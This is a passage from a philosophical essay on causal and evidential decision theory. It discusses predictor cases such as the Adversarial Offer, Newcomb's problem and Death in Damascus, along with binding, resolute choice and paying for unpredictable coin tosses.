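As Schwarz points out, the buyer won't pay the fee if the seller can't predict how he will break Tuesday's tie, since refusing on Monday is then worth $0.50. If the seller is right about the final purchase with probability r, refusing is worth 2 − 3r dollars, so a $0.20 fee is worth paying only when r is above about 73%. A seller who is right 70% of the time could still charge him $0.09.

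### Is it a fault to disagree with one's later self?

Causal theorists already accept some disagreement between an agent's earlier and later choices. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans his brain, a causal agent would pay to bind himself to taking one box, but after the scan he takes both. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't object to this, since the scan ends his influence over the contents of the box. Similarly, if both boxes are transparent, evidential theorists would bind themselves to taking one box before looking, but take both after looking.

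Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday in the Opt-Out case. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer learns nothing about the boxes overnight. The only relevant difference is that on Tuesday he is now choosing whether to buy.

Schwarz argues in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* that this difference is enough. An agent directly controls only what he does now, and should treat his future acts as he would another person's. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two people does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Neither can bring about the other's cooperation, so for a causal theorist the better joint outcome is no reason to cooperate. Likewise, the buyer can't make himself decline on Tuesday by refusing to pay on Monday.

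The comparison with the two prisoners is imperfect, because they want different things, while the buyer wants the same money on both days. Schwarz says, in discussing another sequential case, that agents who care only about the total good can't end up in a tragedy of the commons. The buyer's problem is that on Monday they can't control what they will do on Tuesday.

More control isn't always an advantage, though. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* adapts a case from Ahmed to show this. The predictor puts $100 in an opaque box if she expects the agent to take only that box. A second box is empty. The agent may take one box, take both, or let a fair coin decide. He must then bet on whether her prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. She foresees his decisions perfectly but can't foresee how the coin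 will land.

If the agent faces the choices separately, he can stably take one box and then bet that the predictor was right, for a total of $125. He can't settle on this as a single plan, because if she expected one box, taking both and betting against her would pay $175. The only stable plan is to toss the coin and bet against her, which pays $75 on average. The power to bind his later self therefore lowers the agent's expected total by $50, because it makes the predictor less likely to have filled the box.

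### Following the plan one would have chosen

A buyer who can't bind himself could still do on Tuesday what he would have bound himself to do. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this policy-CDT. It evaluates whole policies, each specifying an act for every decision the agent will face. The Opt-Out case has four: pay to cancel, buy B1, buy B2, or refuse everything. Whatever the boxes contain, refusing everything is $0.20 better than paying to cancel, so policy-CDT never recommends paying to cancel and avoids the sure loss.

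The expected loss remains in the original offer, where there is only one decision and choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. It can remain in the Opt-Out case too. By Monday the prediction has already been made, so buying one of the boxes looks better to the buyer than refusing everything. If he adopts the policy that looks best then, he replaces a certain loss of $0.20 with an average loss of $0.25. He keeps his money only if he follows the policy he would have chosen before Sunday.

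It is hard to say at which earlier moment the agent's policy should be chosen. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an agent who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, undergoes a predictor's brain scan on Friday and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If he should follow the policy that was best just before his first decision, he should take one box, because on Thursday he could still have influenced the scan by binding himself to do so. Without the peppermint, his first decision comes after the scan, and he should take both boxes. A causal theorist may well deny that an unrelated decision about a peppermint can change what he should do on Saturday.

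In their other objection, the buyer's wife decides on Monday whether to pay the $0.20. The couple share a bank account, have the same beliefs and use the same decision theory. If a policy covers only one person's choices, the husband has a single decision and will buy a box. His wife should therefore pay, and the couple are certain to lose $0.20. If a policy covers both people's choices, the theory has to explain when two people count as one agent.

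### Who is to blame when an agent can't bind himself?

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, defend ordinary decision theory in a case where following it leads to a greater loss. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She likes apple, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. She is sure that taking one piece won't affect whether she takes any of the others. If she takes infinitely many others, God will expel her anyway, and if she takes finitely many, one more does no harm. Each piece is therefore worth taking, so she takes them all and is expelled.

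If Eve could bind herself at the start, she could commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that rational people who can't bind themselves may suffer as a result. They compare Eve to a series of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. No adviser can influence the others, so each should recommend taking his piece. The buyer could likewise say that he lost his 20 cents because he couldn't bind himself, not because he was irrational. If he had been able to bind himself on Monday, he would never have paid to cancel the sale.

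Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, generalises this defence into the principle that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. The defence's three proponents confirmed that this was their view. "Binding" here means having extra options that lead straight to the outcome of a whole plan, not having willpower. An agent who always carries out his plans but makes them by ordinary decision theory ends up where he would have without planning.

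The principle helps evidential theorists more than causal theorists. In Arntzenius's baseball example, an evidential theorist who could bind herself before hearing whether she will win would commit to betting on the Yankees, so the example no longer counts against her theory. But in Newcomb's problem, if the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born, a causal theorist can never bind himself early enough to influence it. The principle also doesn't excuse a buyer for buying from the seller if he can bind himself only on Monday, because he would bind himself to buy.

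Binding oneself after the prediction can still save time. Meacham retells a version of Death in Damascus in which the man starts halfway between the cities, an hour from each, with five hours until jackals come for anyone still outside. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there and turns back. He spends four hours wandering in the desert before he has to head for the nearer city. If he could bind himself to walk straight to either city, he would save those four hours, though he would be no safer from Death.

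Meacham rejects the principle because an agent who can bind himself faces a different decision problem, and the fact that he would do well in that problem doesn't justify what a theory tells him to do in the original one. In Meacham's view, causal theorists make the same mistake when they excuse unstable choices by pointing out that a coin would have solved the problem. The inability to bind oneself would be a good excuse if every decision theory led agents who can't bind themselves to disaster, but some don't.

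One of them is Meacham's own cohesive decision theory. It assigns each strategy S, a rule that picks an act for every possible decision problem, the value

C(S) = Σ P₀(w : S) × u₀(w)

where w ranges over the possible worlds, u₀ is the agent's initial utilities and P₀(w : S) is his initial credence in w on the supposition that he follows S. This supposition can be causal or evidential. He then performs whatever act the best strategy picks for his present situation. Meacham suggests that the initial credences may be those the agent should have with no evidence at all, which avoids giving special weight to whatever he happened to believe first.

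Meacham answers the complaint that people should act on their present credences by saying that they do, since the act a strategy prescribes depends on those credences. They just don't use those credences to compare strategies. On the causal version, the buyer declines if following a strategy of declining would have influenced the seller's prediction, but buys if she based her prediction entirely on facts from before he was born.

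The theory's advice can also be bad for someone who won't follow it. Meacham's example is an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar without drinking but expects to give in if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so by the theory she should go. Similarly, if the buyer's best strategy is to refuse everything, the theory implies that he should refuse to pay the $0.20 on Monday, even if he knows he will weaken on Tuesday and buy a box.

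### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) describes resolute choice, which requires more of the agent's character. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and later carries it out because he adopted it, even when he would choose differently if he considered the later decision by itself. The buyer who pays on Monday is instead what decision theorists call a sophisticated chooser, who predicts what he will want on Tuesday and protects himself against it. Unlike resolute choice, Meacham's theory applies even to an agent who never made a plan.

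A buyer who resolved on Saturday to decline, and whom the seller predicts with her usual accuracy, keeps his money. But on Tuesday he has good evidence that both boxes are full, and buying either one looks about $1.63 better than declining. Why should a decision he made on Saturday stop him from taking that profit, when he is free to change his mind and his aims haven't changed?

Arntzenius and colleagues raise this objection in Eve's case. She may declare at the start that she will stop after a million pieces, but once she has eaten them she has a compelling reason to take another. They also reject any rule of rationality that applies only to a sequence of choices. They argue that people make decisions one at a time, so if each decision is rational, there is nothing left to criticise.

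Such objections rest on what McClennen calls separability, the principle that what an agent should do now doesn't depend on decisions he faced earlier or might have faced instead. Policy-CDT violates separability in the peppermint case, and a resolute chooser violates it whenever he sticks to a plan he wouldn't adopt afresh. McClennen accepts such violations because he thinks rationality should be "a positive capacity, not a liability".

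*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) offers a way to defend this attitude without giving up causal reasoning. Greene compares decision theory to an experiment that can vary either the act or the theory the agent uses. If we hold the boxes fixed and vary only the act, buying the right box beats declining. If we vary the theory and let the seller predict each person afresh, people whose theory tells them to decline do $0.25 better on average than those whose theory tells them to buy. Both experiments measure causal effects. But on Tuesday the buyer is choosing an act, and a critic of resolute choice will say that only the first experiment is relevant to him.

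### Turning down a free $1,000

*Frustration and Delay* describes a case in which a causal theorist declines free money because he can't control his later choice. One of two boxes, A and B, contains $1 million. The agent can take A now, take B now, or take $1,000 now and choose a box in five minutes. A brain scan has already predicted which box he will take, now or later, and the organisers put the million in the other one. Taking the $1,000 doesn't affect which box he chooses or what the boxes contain, and is no evidence about either.

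Suppose the scan is 99% accurate. If p is his credence that the million is in A, then

U(A) = $1,000,000 × p  
U(B) = $1,000,000 × (1 − p)  
U(take the $1,000 and wait) = $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000

The first two values add up to $1,000,000, so at least one box is worth $500,000 or more. He therefore takes a box immediately and leaves the $1,000 behind. The proof works whenever the scan is right more than 50.1% of the time.

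Refusing the $1,000 looks like a miscalculation. If the agent is 60% confident that the million is in B, taking the $1,000 won't change that, so it seems he could take it and then choose B. Ahmed replies that the agent can't choose that combination now, because waiting leaves the choice of box to a later self who will pick the empty one 99% of the time. If the agent could bind himself to take B in five minutes, the combination would be worth $601,000 and he would accept the money.

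Deliberating to equilibrium doesn't help the agent, because at least one box is always worth more than waiting. He therefore gives waiting zero credence in every equilibrium, and Joyce's theory forbids it. Armendt's simpler theory forbids it at every stage of deliberation. Unlike the argument from the Opt-Out case, this one doesn't assume that the agent knows he will follow causal decision theory later.

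For the same reason, Ahmed distinguishes it from Spencer's Two Rooms, where an agent who is about to face the Frustrater can first pay $5 to bind himself to take the $40 envelope. A causal theorist who knows that he would otherwise take a box, and probably find it empty, pays the $5 and ends up with $35, although he could have taken the envelope for free.

Causal theorists say it is absurd to leave the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem, because taking it makes no difference to whether one gets the million. Ahmed points out that the same is true here. Joyce has defended the theory in a related case, about paying for a coin toss, by arguing that gambles with the same estimated chances of winning are equally good. Ahmed objects that, by this reasoning, if the agent has even credences now and will have them in five minutes, the later gambles are just as good as the present ones, and they come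 with an extra $1,000.

One possible reply is that the two cases differ when the options are compared state by state. In Newcomb's problem, taking the $1,000 is better whatever the predictor did. Here, whatever the scan found, taking one of the boxes now would pay $1 million, while waiting would probably pay only $1,000. Schwarz's point about control supports this reply, since the agent can take either box now but can't yet decide what to take later. Schwarz's treatment of tie-breaks also suggests that if the scan can't predict how the agent will settle a tie, waiting is worth $501,000 and the agent should take the money. When the scan can predict it, people who wait win $11,000 on average, compared with $10,000 for people who take a box at once.

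## Should one pay for a coin that Death cannot predict?

The agent who left $1,000 behind did so because waiting meant leaving the choice of box to a later self. Ahmed's earlier paper "Dicing with Death" (2014) makes a similar objection using a case that involves no delay. A man in Damascus can pay a small fee for a coin toss that Death can't predict, and under causal decision theory he should refuse, however small the fee. Ahmed considers this a decisive counterexample to the theory. The case also matters for the seller's offer, because the fair coin that Harper used to turn the buyer's average loss of $0.25 into an average gain of $0.50 was free.

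### The merchant's offer

Death has already written Aleppo or Damascus in his book, and his predictions are very reliable. A merchant offers to toss a fair coin for the man, who will go to Aleppo if it lands heads and stay in Damascus if it lands tails. Death could foresee whether the man would buy the toss, but not how the coin would land. Let survival be worth 10, death 0 and the fee d. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, a defence of causal decision theory, reproduces Ahmed's payoffs:

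| | Book names Aleppo; coin lands heads | Book names Aleppo; coin lands tails | Book names Damascus; coin lands heads | Book names Damascus; coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the toss | −d | 10 − d | 10 − d | −d |

One might object that the coin doesn't land heads or tails unless the man buys the toss. Lu answers that the merchant can toss the coin anyway, and proves that adding an irrelevant detail to the states doesn't change any option's causal expected utility.

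Let p be the man's credence that Death is in Damascus. Then

U(Aleppo) = 10p  
U(Damascus) = 10(1 − p)  
U(toss) = 5 − d

The toss is worth 5 − d whatever p is, because a fair coin unconnected with Death's location sends the man to the safe city half the time. The values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more. Any fee above zero therefore makes the toss worse than one of the cities. A free toss would tie with both cities at p = 1/2 and be worse than one of them at any other p.

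An evidential theorist is willing to pay for the toss. If Death is right with probability r about people who choose a city for themselves, each city is worth 10(1 − r), and the toss is still worth 5 − d. The theorist therefore buys the toss if d is below 10r − 5. If r is 0.99, he would pay up to 4.90, almost half the value of his life. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) gets the same recommendation from a formal model in which Death may also toss a coin.

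In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), the man values his life at $1,000, the journey costs $1 and Death is never wrong. Deliberation leaves the man 50.05% confident that he will stay, so each city is worth $499.50 to him. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer a man with the same credences a truly random coin for a price of 1. With the dollar figures above, paying for the toss is worth $498.50 to him, less than either city, so he refuses. An onlooker expects him to die if he refuses and to have an even chance of living if he accepts. The man expects the same, since he is sure that Death will be in whichever city he chooses for himself. Yudkowsky and Soares think this mismatch between what he believes will happen and how he values his options counts against causal decision theory.

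The man's valuations also lead him to bet on surviving. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* reports Yudkowsky's point to Joyce that a man in this equilibrium will pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if he lives, because he values the ticket at about $5.50. So he buys a bet he is practically certain to lose, and turns down a coin that would have given the bet an even chance of winning.

Requiring a ratifiable option doesn't make him pay either. If he supposes that he will buy the toss, he would still rather go straight to a city and save the fee, so buying it isn't ratifiable. The same problem arises with Halpern's coin, which takes a little effort to toss. The ratificationist therefore has no permissible option, even though the merchant is selling the kind of device that was supposed to provide one.

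### Picking and choosing

Joyce defended causal decision theory in a 2018 chapter of Ahmed's collection on Newcomb's problem. Gallow's review of the collection, *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, explains the defence with a version of the case that needs a much weaker predictor. An evil genius has put poison in one of two vials, and the agent must drink from one of them. If she predicted that he would choose a particular vial, she put the poison in that one. She is right 60% of the time. He can pay a tiny amount to choose by tossing a coin instead. She can't foresee how the coin will land, and if she expected him to use it, she tossed a coin of her own to place the poison.

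Joyce rejects the argument that the agent should pay a small fee for the coin because it gives him a 50% chance of living, while choosing for himself gives him only 40%. On Joyce's view, the agent deliberates until he is certain that he won't pay for the coin and equally confident that he will drink from the left vial and from the right. He then thinks each vial is 50% likely to be safe, so the coin offers the same chance of living, but for a fee.

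He still has to drink something, and whenever he leans towards one vial, the other looks better. The same problem appears in Arbital's discussion of the man in Damascus, who will turn around as soon as he notices himself leaving for Aleppo.

Joyce answers that the agent picks a vial rather than choosing one. Gallow quotes him as saying that when we pick, we select among equally good acts "in a way that is not sensitive to differences in utility". Joyce compares the agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. People avoid starving by just taking one. Joyce calls this process "arational", meaning that reasons play no part in it. An agent who notices that he is picking the left vial may come to think the right one is better, but he doesn't reconsider, because his evaluation of the vials no longer controls what he does.

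In his 2009 talk, Joyce had already described the end of deliberation as a "picking" situation. On his account, the agent's credences about his acts are predictions of what he will do while he is still deliberating. Once he reaches equilibrium, they measure how strongly he is motivated towards each act, and he can be more strongly drawn to one without judging it better. This helps explain how he can act without first becoming certain of what he will do, but it doesn't make his picks any harder for someone else to predict.

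### The coin against a later pick

Joyce points out that causal decision theory does recommend the coin in a slightly different problem, where the agent first decides whether to use the coin and picks a vial later if he declines it. He values the later pick by its likely outcome, as the buyer on Monday valued Tuesday's purchase. Since the genius is right about 60% of picks, picking later gives the agent a 40% chance of surviving. If his life is worth 10, the pick is worth 4 and the coin is worth 5, so he will pay up to 1 for the coin.

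The same holds for Ahmed's merchant if the man has to decide about the toss before he is free to pick a city.

| Highest fee worth paying, with life worth 10 | Predictor right 60% of the time | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal theorist, both cities also available now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal theorist, city to be picked later | 1.00 | 2.50 | 4.90 |
| Evidential theorist, in either problem | 1.00 | 2.50 | 4.90 |
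| Gallow's pairwise comparison, both cities also available now | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.45 |

The last row uses Gallow's comparison for ranking unstable options. If the man buys the toss, he would have been better off by d going straight to a city. If he goes straight to a city, he would have been better off by 10r − 5 − d buying the toss. The second figure is larger when d is below 5r − 2.5, half of what an evidential theorist would pay.

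Joyce suggests that people who feel they should pay for the coin when all three options are available are confusing that problem with the one in which they would pick later. That confusion would explain the intuition without conceding anything to Ahmed, provided there is a good reason to treat the two problems differently.

### Gallow's objection

Gallow finds Joyce's defence compelling in many ways but can't see what that reason is. He doesn't object in general to a theory that treats a choice in two steps differently from one made all at once; his puzzle is about picking. When the coin and both vials are available, the agent's reasoning ends in a tie, and an arational process then picks an option. While the agent is still reasoning, that process lies in the future, just as it does in the other problem, and it is just as likely to lead him to the poison. The only difference is that in one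 problem he picks as soon as he stops reasoning, and in the other he has another round of reasoning first.

Suppose the agent has reached the tie and asks what to do. A follower of Joyce tells him to pick. The agent replies that picking isn't one of his options, and that he shouldn't choose it if it were, because it has a 60% chance of killing him. The follower must agree that the agent should never choose to put himself in a position to pick. But each vial is permissible, and picking will lead him to one of them, so he may pick.

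This difference has the odd consequence that the price the agent will pay for a coin depends on when the merchant leaves, even if the poison and the agent's habits stay the same. The agent will pay nothing if the merchant stays in the room until the agent drinks, but up to 1 for the same coin if the merchant leaves a second before the agent is allowed to touch the vials.

A causal theorist could reply that the agent has more control when the vials are within reach. He can drink from the left vial now, and his evidence gives it an even chance of being safe. If he has to wait, the most he can do now is allow a later pick. This reply is also the best answer to Ahmed's case of the $1,000, and it is supported by Schwarz's account of why an agent should treat his future acts like another person's. But extra control is useful only if the agent has some reason to choose one vial over the other, and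 at the tie he has none. He can't aim at the safe vial, and when he stops trying to, he makes the same pick that he would have paid to avoid a moment earlier.

Joyce can't defend his position by saying that decision theory evaluates only acts, and not how people come to perform them. On that defense, drinking from either vial is permissible, so an agent who ends up doing either has done nothing wrong. But the coin is also just a way of ending up with one vial or the other, and in the two-step problem Joyce's agent pays for it because it is less likely to lead to the poison. Joyce therefore has to hold that how the agent ends up with a vial stops mattering once the vials are within reach, which is the claim that Gallow wants him to justify.

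Telling the agent never to pay would make the two problems agree. But the agent would then have to ignore good evidence about a future event just because the event is his own pick, and a causal theorist has no reason to ignore evidence when predicting the future.

### Lu's defence

Lu accepts Ahmed's calculation but denies that buying the toss is the only rational choice. Lu argues, in part, that the man doesn't need the merchant, because he can randomize for free if he can become a chance device just by reasoning, as Harper suggested, or if he can flip the penny he would have paid.

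A free device helps only if Death can't predict it either. Levinstein and Soares let the man toss a mental coin of any bias, but they assume that Death can predict how it lands, since he would otherwise be a poor predictor. The coin therefore doesn't protect the man, even though he sees no pattern in it. In Ahmed's problem, the merchant has the only coin that Death can't predict. Armendt, though not a critic of causal decision theory, warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it. Even if the man had a free, unpredictable coin, plain causal decision theory wouldn't require him to toss it.

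Lu's more ambitious argument is that Death's power needs an explanation. After deliberating to equilibrium, the man has no idea which city he will pick, so Lu asks how Death could have known weeks earlier. One possible explanation is that Death fitted statistical models to the man's past behaviour. But the man has never been in this situation before, and someone who had survived several such meetings would have good reason to doubt Death's skill. The other is that Death simulated the man's thinking. Lu thinks that even a perfect simulation would only get as far as the tie, because nothing in the man's reasoning determines which city he then picks. If neither explanation works, the man may not be able to believe coherently that he is in the situation Ahmed describes.

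The argument about simulation infers too quickly that nobody can foresee what the man himself can't. Although a copy of his reasoning would stop at the tie, a copy of his brain would go on to pick a city. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that someone could in principle predict any physical agent that chooses deterministically by copying it atom by atom. If the man habitually takes the first option in alphabetical order, knowing that habit would be enough to predict him.

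Neal also thinks that near-perfect prediction requires simulating the person's thoughts, but draws a different conclusion. If a simulation of a person is itself conscious, then someone facing Newcomb's problem can't tell whether he is the real participant or the simulation. His choice may therefore determine whether the box is filled, so a causal theorist should take only one box. The same idea doesn't justify buying the merchant's coin. If the man is the simulation, going to Aleppo sends Death there, which is fatal only if the real man goes to Aleppo too. His choice doesn't cause the real man's choice, so the values of the two cities again add up to 10, and at least one city is worth 5 or more.

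Ahmed's argument doesn't need a nearly perfect predictor. Gallow's genius is right only 60% of the time, and the coin is still worth 1 to an evidential theorist and nothing to a causal theorist. The genius could reach that accuracy by using records of how other people pick between left and right, so Lu's doubts about one-off encounters and perfect simulations do little to undermine this case.

### Two penalty kicks

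Lu also argues that people want to buy the toss because they have a different situation in mind. In the first of two examples, a goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties by watching the kicker's muscles and face. The kicker has a gadget that gives him an electric shock and randomizes the direction of his kick at the last moment, leaving a small scar on his hand. He should use it, as causal decision theory recommends, because the goalkeeper hasn't made his prediction yet and the shock makes his observations useless.

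In the second example, the goalkeeper has the same record but predicts the direction when the kicker steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu hopes most people will agree that in this case the gadget would scar the kicker without helping him. Death is like the second goalkeeper because he made his prediction long ago. According to Lu, people favour the coin because they imagine it interferes with the prediction, as the gadget does in the first example.

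But it is hard to believe that a goalkeeper with his eyes closed would save 99% of penalties, and someone who quietly doubts it will see no point in the gadget. If we accept the record, kickers who choose a side themselves score 1% of the time, and kickers who use the gadget score half the time. The gadget then looks attractive again, even though everyone knows the goalkeeper has already decided which way to dive.

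Joyce's own contrast also counts against this diagnosis. Suppose the second goalkeeper has made his prediction, and the kicker must now decide whether to set the gadget to go off when he kicks or to pick a side when he reaches the ball. Under causal decision theory, he should set the gadget and accept the scar, because his later pick will probably match the prediction. So a causal theorist can have good reason to give something up for randomness even after the prediction has been made, and people who want the coin needn't be imagining that it changes Death's plans.

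Lu concedes that causal theorists will do badly if Ahmed's problem is genuine and the man has no free way to randomize. Lu blames the bizarre situation, and notes that one could just as easily invent a demon who punishes people for deliberating as causal theorists do. Death differs from this demon because he is equally likely to find anyone who chooses a city without the coin, whatever theory they follow, and anyone can buy the toss.

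Schwarz weakens the intuition in another way, in a post also called *Dicing with death*. Suppose the man must lose both arms to toss the coin. An evidential theorist will still toss it if he values his arms at less than 5 and Death is practically never wrong. But if the man is fairly sure that he will toss the coin, he should think that Death is equally likely to be in either city. Going straight to Aleppo then gives him the same chance of survival as tossing, and he keeps his arms. Schwarz suspects that people favour the toss because they can see that neither city is a rational choice and assume that some option must be.

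Schwarz distinguishes four cases. In one, Death can foresee how the man's indecision will end but not how the coin will land, and Schwarz thinks no choice or state of indecision is then stable. He considers saying that decision theory is silent here, or adding a rule that ranks unstable states by what each is worth to someone in it. This rule ranks deciding to toss the coin first. With a perfect Death, that decision is worth 5 − d and everything else is worth 0. A causal theorist who adopted the rule would therefore pay as much for the coin as an evidential theorist, and would give up his arms on the same terms.

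### A coin for the seller's customer

Suppose a merchant next to the seller will, for one cent, toss a coin to choose between B1 and B2. The seller can't predict how the coin will land, and if she predicted that the buyer would use it, she filled one of the boxes at random. The buyer still pays her $1 for the chosen box.

The toss is worth the average of the two boxes, minus the merchant's fee. The better box is worth at least as much as the average, so the buyer always prefers buying that box outright to paying for the toss. If his credences are even and there is no chance that the seller expected him to decline, his valuations compare with an onlooker's as follows.

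| | Value to the buyer at the moment of choice | Value to an onlooker |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a box outright | $0.50 | −$0.25 |
| Pay one cent and let the coin choose | $0.49 | $0.49 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 |

The buyer and the onlooker disagree about both the purchase he is willing to make and the one he refuses. To the onlooker, using the coin instead of picking a box is worth $0.50 + $0.25 = $0.75 before the fee. The buyer won't pay one cent for it. If his credences are uneven, someone would have to pay him to use it. The earlier buyer, who valued B2 at $1.10 and a free toss at $0.65, would want at least $0.45 to toss the coin.

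On Monday, the day before the sale, he sees the coin as the onlooker does. If the merchant will hold him to using it on Tuesday, and he can't bind himself in any other way, the toss is worth $0.50 to him and leaving the choice open is worth −$0.25, so he would pay up to $0.75 for the coin. At a price of $0.60, he would accept and lose $0.10 on average. An evidential theorist would never pay more than $0.50 for the coin on either day, because without it he would decline.

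## What the predictor can foresee, and where the loss then falls

To an onlooker, the merchant's coin was worth $0.75 more than a purchase the buyer made for himself. This was because the seller could foresee which box he would pick but not how the coin would land. If she could foresee both equally well, or neither, the coin would make no difference. So it isn't enough to know how often a predictor is right. We also need to know which of these things she can foresee:

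- the act, meaning which box the buyer ends up with, if any
- the decision to randomize, such as reaching for a coin
- the coin's outcome
- the tie-break, meaning whatever turns a state of indecision into an act

A buyer can end up with a box by deciding on it, tossing a coin or breaking a tie. A seller who is right 75% of the time in each of these cases must have some skill at predicting coin tosses and tie-breaks as well as decisions.

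It may not be possible to tell from the predictor's overall record which skills she has. In Neal's example from Newcomb's problem, half the participants use a chance device that gives a 0.8 probability of taking one box, and the other half use one that gives a probability of 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart but can't foresee what the devices will select. By predicting each group's likelier choice, she is right about 80% of the people who take one box and 80% of those who take both. But a participant who has settled on a 0.8 probability of taking one box can work out that she predicted one box, so the 80% figure no longer applies to him once he supposes that he takes both.

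The seller could reach her 75% accuracy in the same way if half her customers set their devices to pick B1 with probability 0.75 and the other half with probability 0.25. Each customer would lose $0.25 on average. Yet after choosing a setting, each could infer which box was full and would want to choose it directly for a $2 profit.

### Death with and without the merchant

In *Dicing with death*, Schwarz goes through the combinations for the man in Damascus. Survival is again worth 10, the merchant's coin costs d, and Death is almost never wrong about anything he can foresee.

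| What Death can foresee | Causal theorist who stays undecided | Evidential theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d, by tossing |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0, by going to either city |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − d, by tossing |
| Both | 0 | 0, whatever he does |

The causal theorist does better in the first two rows, and the evidential theorist does better in the third, which is Ahmed's original case. Without the merchant, the payoff depends only on whether Death can foresee how the undecided man breaks the tie. The man gets 5 if Death can't foresee this and 0 if Death can.

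The first two rows favor causal decision theory less than they seem to, because they are based on the assumption that an evidential theorist has to choose a city or pay for the toss. If he could leave the choice to his own indecision, he would value that at 5 too, and would do as well as the causal theorist.

### Why a foreseen tie-break leaves nothing stable

The zeros in the causal column are based on the assumption that the man stays undecided. Schwarz argues that the man can't rationally stay undecided if Death foresees the tie-break. On Skyrms's model, being undecided is worth the average value of going to the two cities, which is 5 when the man's credences are even. But if Death will be waiting wherever the tie-break sends him, the man is certain to die, and his indecision is worth 0.

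He still doesn't know where Death is, so going straight to Aleppo or staying in Damascus would each give him an even chance of surviving. Each act is worth 5, and indecision is worth less. But if he decides on Aleppo, Damascus looks safe, and vice versa. Deciding to pay for the merchant's coin isn't stable either, because of the fee.

The man values going to Aleppo at 5 even though he is sure to die. He calculates this causal value by holding Death's location fixed and considering what would happen if he went to Aleppo. He is sure to die because Death's location matches the tie-break, and the calculation does not include that match.

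In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow objects that Brouwer's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium. Suppose we add indecision as a third option, worth 0 wherever Death is. The only equilibrium gives that option no credence and each city a credence of one half. But someone with those credences is undecided, so the theory would both require and forbid indecision. Gallow concludes that indecision shouldn't count as an option. Schwarz agrees that it isn't a further option but thinks it can still be the solution to a decision problem. If so, any special drawbacks of indecision, including being foreseeable, must count against it.

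Arntzenius responds differently. On his view, an undecided person just has certain credences, and decision theory doesn't cover how they lead to an act. Schwarz thinks decision theory should provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and he also doubts that Arntzenius's response works. Suppose Death is right only 60% of the time, but his sister kills anyone who finishes deliberating while still unsure of their own choice. The man should apparently just settle on one of the cities, which gives him a 40% chance of surviving, even though neither city is ratifiable.

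A version of the Adversarial Offer has the same feature. Suppose the seller is right 60% of the time about buyers who firmly decide on a box, and 95% of the time about buyers who break a tie. A buyer who firmly decides on B1 gains $0.20 on average, although he will think that B2 was the better choice. A buyer who breaks a tie loses $0.85 on average.

Insisting on stability can also have terrible results. In another of Schwarz's cases, the god Dionysos will probably foresee the agent's choice, including how the agent breaks a tie.

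| | Predicted: Aleppo | Predicted: Damascus | Predicted: Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Going to Homs means being tortured, but it is the only ratifiable act, because someone who decides on it expects Dionysos to release poison gas in the other two cities. An agent who is undecided between Aleppo and Damascus would lose at most 1, but that indecision isn't stable if Dionysos foresees the tie-break. Schwarz can imagine defending the trip to Homs in the way that causal theorists defend taking both boxes, but isn't sure whether to accept that defence. Gallow would go to Aleppo or Damascus, but would switch to Homs if the gas were worth −30 instead of −25.

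Schwarz's most detailed suggestion for avoiding Homs is to assess groups of options as well as single options. A group's value is the average value of its members, and a group passes if it looks better than the options outside it, supposing the agent does something in the group. The agent then chooses from the best group that passes. The group of Aleppo and Damascus passes easily. If no state of indecision within the best group is stable, the agent may choose any option in it.

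This suggestion doesn't protect the seller's customer, because he may buy a box whichever group he uses. If he supposes that he buys one of the boxes, with equal credence in each, then each box is worth $0.50 and declining is worth $0, so the pair passes. The group of all three options passes trivially, because no option lies outside it, and with equal weights it is worth about $0.58.

Requiring stability helps in the variant where the seller leaves both boxes empty if she predicts a refusal. If she can foresee how the agent will break the tie, being undecided between the boxes is no longer stable, and declining is the only stable choice. Arntzenius's rule of choosing the best equilibrium had favoured the undecided state.

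### The same four cases for the seller

In the original offer, a buyer who deliberates to equilibrium expects to gain $0.50 from either box. If the seller has probability a of correctly predicting which box his tie-break selects, the earlier formula gives him an average result of 2 − 3a dollars. He therefore loses $0.25 on average if a is 0.75. If she can only guess, a is 0.5 and he gains $0.50 on average, as he expected. His credences and reasoning are the same in every case, so whether he loses on average depends entirely on how well she can predict his tie-break, which his deliberation doesn't settle.

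Now give the buyer a free coin, and let the seller foresee things with 75% accuracy or not at all.

| What the seller can foresee | Buyer who lets his tie-break decide | Buyer who tosses the coin | Evidential theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50, by tossing |
| Only the coin | $0.50 | −$0.25 | $0, by declining |
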